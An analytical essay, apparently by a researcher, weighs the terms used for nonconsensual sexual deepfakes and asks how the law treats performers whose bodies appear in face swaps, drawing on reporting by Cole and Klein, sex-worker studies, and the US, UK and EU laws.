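Rousay's thesis argues for the term "sexual deepfakes" because, in George's summary, it better captures the violation, the abuse and the lack of consent. The word "sexual" does help, because it describes the picture without making it sound like a product. It is less clear how the term captures a lack of consent, since the custom clips that Naughty America offered to make with willing performers and customers would also be sexual deepfakes. The term is therefore useful for asking whether a given video is wrong, but a writer who wants to say that it is wrong has to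 add another word.

The term NCII specifies the lack of consent, and it suits Cole's argument that sharing a synthetic image is much like sharing a stolen one. She used the full phrase in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026), about sites that prosecutors said held sexual images of some 1,200 people. The term's weakness is the word "intimate". The same article mentions a newer kind of picture on X, which 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* had covered the month before. Users slightly alter photographs of well-known women to give them more revealing clothes or different bodies, often without showing full nudity. It would be odd to call a photograph from a public event "intimate" because someone has lowered the neckline. The word is also awkward for performers, whose scenes were never private.

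"Image-based sexual abuse" avoids the word "intimate" and is the broadest of the three. Researchers began to settle on it around 2014, Maddocks told The 19th, and it can cover a deepfake, a private photograph that an ex-boyfriend posts, or a video of a physical assault. She likes it because practitioners who treat survivors see symptoms very similar to those of other sexual abuse. The 19th adds that a law using such a broad term would not need rewriting for every new technology. Its drawback is that it doesn't indicate whether the pictures are real.

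Calling the pictures "sexual abuse imagery" also assumes that they are abusive, which is the point in dispute. In her Michigan article for 404 Media, Cole wrote that legislation was catching up with the notion that "AI-generated sexual abuse imagery is abusive", which is true by definition. The people who most need persuading, such as the one in three daily AI users who told Malwarebytes that making such pictures is okay, are unlikely to accept the term.

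"Nonconsensual sexual deepfake", the phrase Cole used with Kaul Padte, may be the best term for her purposes. It makes clear that the picture is synthetic and sexual, and that what is wrong with it is the lack of consent. But it is long, and like every other term here, it doesn't indicate that a second person's body may be in the video.

### The case for the familiar words

Buster dislikes the phrase "revenge porn", but she told The 19th that many survivors search for help under that term, so her firm's website uses it alongside "image-based sexual abuse". George cites Rousay's case for "sexual deepfakes" in a footnote but uses "deepfake pornography" throughout. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed Mr. Deepfakes as a violation of human rights, but listed the site's closure under the title *Notorious AI-Powered Deepfake Porn Site Shuts Down* (2025).

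Researchers also need the familiar words. When Craanen and her colleague Chiara Puglielli studied how nudify tools spread, they called the problem "synthetic intimate image abuse", but they searched for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app". Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one such tool in the first 20 results. Searching only for the academic term would presumably have missed most of these tools.

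The terms people find familiar can change, however. Stabile pointed out that 10 to 15 years earlier, "revenge porn" was usually called a "sex tape", which did not imply any wrongdoing.

AI-made erotica that shows no real person also needs a name. "Creating fake erotic images is not inherently bad," Maddocks said in Reissman's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving*. In her view, the harm comes when someone makes and distributes fake nudes of people without their consent. On Science Friday, Farid likewise distinguished explicit AI material "where nobody's identifiable" from what Grok was doing. Cole seems to want a name for this genre too, since she called an episode with the porn historian Noelle Perdue *Why AI Porn Sucks*. They discussed AI porn alongside sexbots and parody films.

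This is a good reason to keep "AI porn" or "fake porn" in the language, but also a reason not to use either for sexual deepfakes. If one phrase covers both an invented woman and somebody's classmate, a reader cannot tell from it whether there is a victim. Maddocks noted in the same interview that the boundary between invented and real people is not perfectly clean, because image generators are trained on pictures of real people, many of them shared without their consent.

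## Performers' bodies, sex workers and the law

All of these names leave out the body performer. Cole wrote an essay about performers for 404 Media, *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind*, when members of Congress were proposing federal laws on AI-generated sexual images. Her author page there places it shortly before her story on one of those proposals, Senator Ted Cruz's Take It Down bill, which dates the essay to about the start of June 2024.

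Cole wrote that "there are at least two people in every deepfake", the target and someone whose face an algorithm has covered, "leaving their body exposed". The second person is almost always a porn worker, who makes a living with that body and chooses carefully who gets to see it. Cole complained that news stories treat the target as the only victim. She added that deepfakes would not exist without sex workers and a disregard for their "labor, boundaries, and bodily autonomy".

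Not every deepfake uses a performer's body. Nudified pictures don't, and Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that recognizable performers' bodies had become less and less common in deepfakes. But a face swap does use a second person's body, and the question is whether that wrongs her. A sceptic could say it doesn't, because she agreed to have sex on camera, strangers had already watched the scene, and the new face makes her harder to recognize.

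In the same article, the journalist Jessica Klein describes a New York psychotherapist, whom she calls Jennifer, who made porn in her early twenties. In 2023 Jennifer ran a new professional headshot through a facial recognition program to see whether it would find her old videos. It found one with another woman's face on it, which Jennifer recognized as hers only by the garish background of a shoot from around 2013. The program had matched what was left of her cheekbones, brow and chin. She told Klein that it was terrible to know she was "part of somebody else's abuse". She objected to someone using her body to hurt another woman, not to people having seen her naked, and the sceptic's argument does not address that complaint.

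### Privacy or bodily integrity

*Body Doubles*, a 2018 essay in the magazine Real Life, had already asked what rights performers have when someone "digitally decapitates" them, to adapt its phrase. It attributes part of the neglect to treating revenge porn and deepfakes as leaks of private information. The essay argues that privacy has protected women poorly, because courts long used it as a reason not to interfere with violence at home. It also easily becomes a duty to be modest, so that people blame a woman who has shown her body for whatever follows. Porn performers face a more immediate difficulty, because privacy law tends to protect people who had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and someone who willingly published explicit scenes will struggle to show that she had one.

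The essay favors the idea of bodily integrity, a person's right to decide what happens to their body, and extends it to recordings. It quotes the actor Jennifer Lawrence, who said of her stolen nude photographs, "it's my body", and other victims who compared the experience to rape. None of them talked about disclosure or data. It also cites a 1967 Texas case, *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, in which the court held that the law's protection of the body covers anything "practically identified with it", such as clothing or a cane in the hand. The essay argues that if a cane counts, a video through which a performer expresses herself might too.

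This is a stretch as a legal argument. The cane is in somebody's hand when another person grabs it, but a copy of a film on a stranger's computer isn't touching anyone. Also, most of the victims quoted had lost control of private pictures, which doesn't happen to a body performer. But bodily integrity describes the wrong better than ordinary privacy does. It gives the performer the same standing as the film star whose face covers hers, because the test is whether the performer agreed to the alteration, not whether she had undressed in public before.

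*Body Doubles* too quickly dismisses a more careful version of the privacy argument. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information carries the expectations of the setting in which someone shared it, so publishing it once does not release it for every purpose. On that theory, a performer who sells a scene to subscribers has a good complaint if someone uses it for a face swap. The essay objects that this still treats a body as sensitive information, like a password. That may be true, but the theory reaches the right verdict, and it seems close to Cole's point that performers choose who sees their bodies. The essay's appeal to bodily integrity also needs a limit. It claims a right against having representations of one's body "fundamentally altered without consent", which would seem to rule out much collage and caricature.

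The essay is not optimistic about the courts, noting that the legal system still treats sex workers as "unrapeable." It suggests starting with informal norms.

### A performer, a contract and a stranger

Suppose a performer agreed to make a film in 2013 and signed its copyright over to the studio, and a stranger has now put a celebrity's face on the performer's body.

By Cole's idea of consent, the performer has a straightforward complaint because she never agreed to the stranger's video. Silverstein told Klein that older contracts may let a publisher do anything with the footage, using any technology that exists or is later discovered. The stranger can't rely on such a clause, because the performer granted those rights to the studio. The clause matters if the studio makes the face swap itself or sells someone a licence to do it. The studio would then have her signature but hardly her consent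 to that use, since people signing in 2013 were thinking about the move from tape to disc, not about AI. Jennifer calls these risks "retroactively placed".

However, this kind of wrong does not automatically give someone a legal claim. In 2025, Michigan made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of someone without their written consent. According to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*, the offence concerns harm to "an individual falsely depicted" whom a reasonable viewer could identify. That describes the celebrity, but the law probably does not protect the performer, because she really did what the video shows and the maker has covered her face, which is how most people would recognize her.

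Most of Klein's legal sources recommend using copyright, at least to get a face swap taken down. Silverstein once used a copyright subpoena to identify who had posted a video of a client with a very well-known tattoo, and the poster removed the video. The company Takedown Piracy records tens of thousands of tiny visual details from a video as a "fingerprint", which still matches after someone has replaced the face. It has fingerprinted more than half a billion videos and had 130 million removed from Google, but it has not counted how many were face swaps.

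All of this helps whoever owns the film, which in this case is the studio. The studio may have closed or lost interest, and the performer can only ask it to act. An independent creator who kept her rights is better placed, so some old arguments about contracts now matter more. According to a report in Salon, Sheri's Ranch, a legal brothel in Nevada, offered its workers a contract giving it "irrevocable, worldwide, perpetual" rights to content they made on its property. The workers began a union drive, and the brothel has dismissed seven of them, according to one of its leaders. One worker, Genevieve Dahl, never shows her face online and feared that the brothel could put it into "some kind of AI composite". Even owners have limited power, because many sites that host pirated porn are in places such as Russia or the Seychelles, where a US copyright notice has little effect.

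Privacy law helps the performer least. Her earlier publication is one problem. Another is that US law doesn't really treat such a video as an invasion of privacy if the body has no unique markers, "because we don't know who to attribute it to", Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Klein. Plaintiffs in other NCII cases have won by claiming intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim also requires the court to know who is in the picture, and it may require proof that the maker meant to harm that person. Someone making a fake of a film star has probably never thought about the performer. He can also defeat her claim by removing an identifying mark such as a birthmark.

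If software generates the whole body, even these claims mostly disappear, because there is no scene to fingerprint and nobody to recognize. Performers' work is very likely in the training material, but Hany Farid told Klein that the models are "a black box", so no performer can prove that hers is. Other kinds of creators are still fighting in court over whether such training is fair use. Stephen Casper, who researches deepfakes at MIT, thinks it is in a sense nonconsensual to train on porn that people made ten years ago with quite different expectations. He is probably right, but the wrong is now spread thinly over thousands of people. It resembles what has happened to illustrators and journalists, whose work trains a system that may replace them, more than what happened to Jennifer. Cole says deepfake makers disregard labour and bodily autonomy, and labour fits this case much better.

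AI can also copy a performer in full, which makes her a deepfake target in the usual sense. Tanya Tate learned that a man had sent $20,000 to a scammer who used a deepfake to pose as her. Octavia Red, who does not film anal scenes, told Klein she was sure fake ones of her existed and worried that viewers would watch those instead of subscribing. Some performers have licensed AI versions of themselves, partly to have a contract that proves ownership. One performer explained to Klein how her contract with Spicey AI, a company that offered such licenses, protected her, but the company shut down within months.

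### What sex workers report

The best published evidence on performers whose bodies are used in deepfakes is Klein's article, which is based on interviews with performers, lawyers, academics and a piracy company. Only Jennifer describes at length finding her own body with someone else's face on it. Most of the other reports are second-hand, from Silverstein's clients. The interviews show that this happens and can hurt performers badly, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

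Varen's *Deepfakes and Sex Work* (2026), a study by the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance (ESWA), gathered evidence more systematically, drawing on more than six months of research. An anonymous 15-minute survey was open to sex workers across Europe and Central Asia. National Ugly Mugs, a British organization that supports sex workers, advertised it in August 2025. ESWA also paid €30 for hour-long interviews, for which it looked for adults currently in sex work who had either been harmed by deepfakes or used AI tools to their own benefit. People chosen that way can describe the kinds of thing that happen but not how common they are. Including the second group is interesting because most writing on deepfakes doesn't consider that sex workers might want to use the technology.

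For AlgorithmWatch's investigation *Click, Strip, Repeat*, Ana Ornelas interviewed sex workers and other victims and analysed 25 victims' accounts. Ornelas also works for ESWA and co-wrote the literature review for its study, so the two sources are not independent. Annie, a sex worker from Poland, had to move house after an ex-girlfriend sent nudified pictures to Annie's family and details in the original photographs revealed the address. Kelly, a refugee in Turkey, received fake nudes from a colleague who threatened to report them to the authorities. Every sex worker Ornelas interviewed lost income because they became afraid to advertise.

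These people were targets, not the performers whose bodies were used, so their stories do little to confirm Cole's claim about the second person in a face swap. They show another way laws can leave sex workers behind. Laura, a British sex worker, found an altered picture of herself kissing someone famous. The police told her they could do little because, with an AI-generated photo, they couldn't know whether it was really her. Platforms often ask for identifying information before they remove a picture, and providing it is a serious risk for someone who works under another name. People also asked Laura what she had expected when she posted that kind of content. But Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro who, as far as the article indicates, has never done sex work, heard almost the same words from her friends.

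### Cole on remedies

In the January 2026 interview with Science Friday, Cole said we need "guardrails and regulations and good laws". She thought that suspending Grok from the app store until its owners cleaned it up would be a "very basic" penalty, and that it would be "a free-for-all" if the company faced no consequences. Her longer-term answer, which she expected to take 10 to 15 years, was to reduce stigma against sex workers and teach consent early.

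Cole's reporting on bad laws gives some idea of what she would consider a good one, though she did not say. On her author page, the line beneath her 2024 article on age-verification laws calls them "invasive and ineffective". These US state laws make porn sites check visitors' identity documents. Pornhub responded by blocking whole states, and Klein reports that the laws cut performers' income by reducing traffic and adding the cost of the checks.

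The British example is harsher. On 6 November 2026, new offences under the UK's Crime and Policing Act came into force, covering the possession or publication of porn that shows strangulation or suffocation, and some incest role-play, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content*, Cole (2026) herself called the law "vague and overbroad". The site Clips4Sale immediately restricted 392 of the 506 videos by one creator, Sophia Truee, who films herself alone, talking to the camera. Truee called the change devastating and feared that it would wipe out 20 years of work. Another creator, Madame Caramel, went from 900 clips to 198. The site described the restrictions as a "precautionary measure" for British buyers and said it would restore clips that passed a review, so some of the losses may be temporary.

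On Science Friday, Cole did not mention moral panic or FOSTA-SESTA, the 2018 US law that made websites liable for hosting advertisements for prostitution. Decriminalize Sex Work's *The New York Times Covers Deepfake Pornography* argues that the law pushed sex workers and trafficking victims into more dangerous situations. Notes from a research launch, published by the British regulator Ofcom, record that it led to the closure of Facebook pages where sex workers warned each other about bad clients. One could reasonably guess from what Cole writes about the UK that she agrees with these criticisms.

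Her preferred remedy has a drawback that she did not discuss. It relies on Apple, which already keeps many sexual apps out of its store. Farid also wanted card companies to cut off nudify sites. Sex workers already have trouble with these companies. In 2024, Cole reported on adult creators rushing to hold sales after Gumroad, an online shop service, banned work made mainly "for sexual purposes". In a survey described in Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer*, 88.4% of the 344 sex workers who had lost access to a platform said their income fell. Strict enforcement of app store rules against Grok is good only if the rules distinguish between sex and abuse, and Apple's mostly don't.

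### What the laws target

The easiest way to compare these laws is by what each one acts on.

| Law | What it targets | Use to a body performer | Risk to consensual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's deepfake law | People who make or post sexual deepfakes | Probably little | Low |
| Take It Down Act (US) | NCII, which sites must remove within 48 hours of a report | Uncertain | False reports against lawful scenes |
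| EU ban on nudify tools | Software | None against a swap made from her footage | Low, if it spares tools for consenting adults |
| UK pornography offences | Certain kinds of scene, whether or not the performers agreed | None | High |
| State age-verification laws (US) | Access to porn sites | None | Lost visitors and higher costs |

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, comes closest to Cole's principle because its test is whether the person shown agreed. It also makes publishing NCII a crime. 404 Media reported that the first man sentenced under it, James Strahler, received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated images and threats of violence. Critics object to the act's removal rule. Farid told Klein that people could report lawful porn as nonconsensual, and Goldman thinks the act allows a "coordinated effort to scrub adult content from the internet". Kate Ruane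 of the Center for Democracy and Technology had warned Cole in June 2024 that platforms would guess, and would censor marginalized groups most. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, feared "a sea of false reports". These are predictions, and none of these critics points to a performer who has lost work this way. What happened at Clips4Sale does show how a cautious platform behaves when the penalty for leaving something up is much worse than for taking it down.

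The EU's ban on nudify tools, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, avoids that problem because it doesn't require anyone to judge individual pictures or take down performers' clips. But it is hard to enforce. Anne Craanen told Klein that these services often reappear under new names after app stores remove them, and AlgorithmWatch's Lejla Podgoršek has found some presented as romantic companion apps. Developers also have a strong financial incentive to evade the ban. AlgorithmWatch cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project that such apps have had 483 million downloads and earned more than $122 million.

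Limits on adult content in general don't fit the consent view. The UK offences apply to a scene that every performer wanted to make, but would not apply to a face swap of an ordinary scene. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) describes new offences against sexual abuse that relies on technology, which are also in the Crime and Policing Act. One part of the act may therefore protect a sex worker in Britain while another causes her to lose most of her catalogue.

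### The case for broad rules

Supporters of broad rules have a serious argument, starting with the need for speed. Cole said on Science Friday that targets most want the pictures to stop spreading. If a target must first prove who she is and that she never agreed, strangers have days to make copies. Clare McGlynn, a British law professor, has called for court orders that would get material "swiftly deleted or removed". The lawyer Carrie Goldberg argues that platforms won't act unless they are liable for what they host. Many people would accept some lawful porn disappearing for a while as a result, and a performer who finds her own body in a face swap might too.

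The argument is stronger when the victims are children. In a 2023 survey of 1,040 minors aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a child-protection charity, 11% believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. The figure doesn't count actual cases, but 404 Media has reported on one at a Pennsylvania high school where five girls were targets. Schools need to act quickly in such cases, and they don't have to investigate consent first because a 14-year-old can't give it.

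Both points support removing a particular picture quickly after a complaint, but not restricting porn in general, which would not have got the pictures of those five girls taken down any sooner. Sexual images of children are already illegal, however they are made. A fast removal rule can also protect performers without delaying the first removal if it penalizes false reports, restores wrongly removed clips quickly, and lets people complain without giving a platform their legal name.

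Part of the case for the UK offences has nothing to do with removal, though, and the performers' consent doesn't rebut it. Baroness Bertin, who led an official review of pornography, said in a UK government announcement that incest-themed porn is harmful because it normalizes child sexual abuse. Her concern about the effect on viewers applies even if the performers were adults who enjoyed their work, so anyone who disagrees with her has to argue about the evidence for that effect. Cole objects that the law is vague and covers too much, but that objection would not apply to a clear and narrow ban on the same material.
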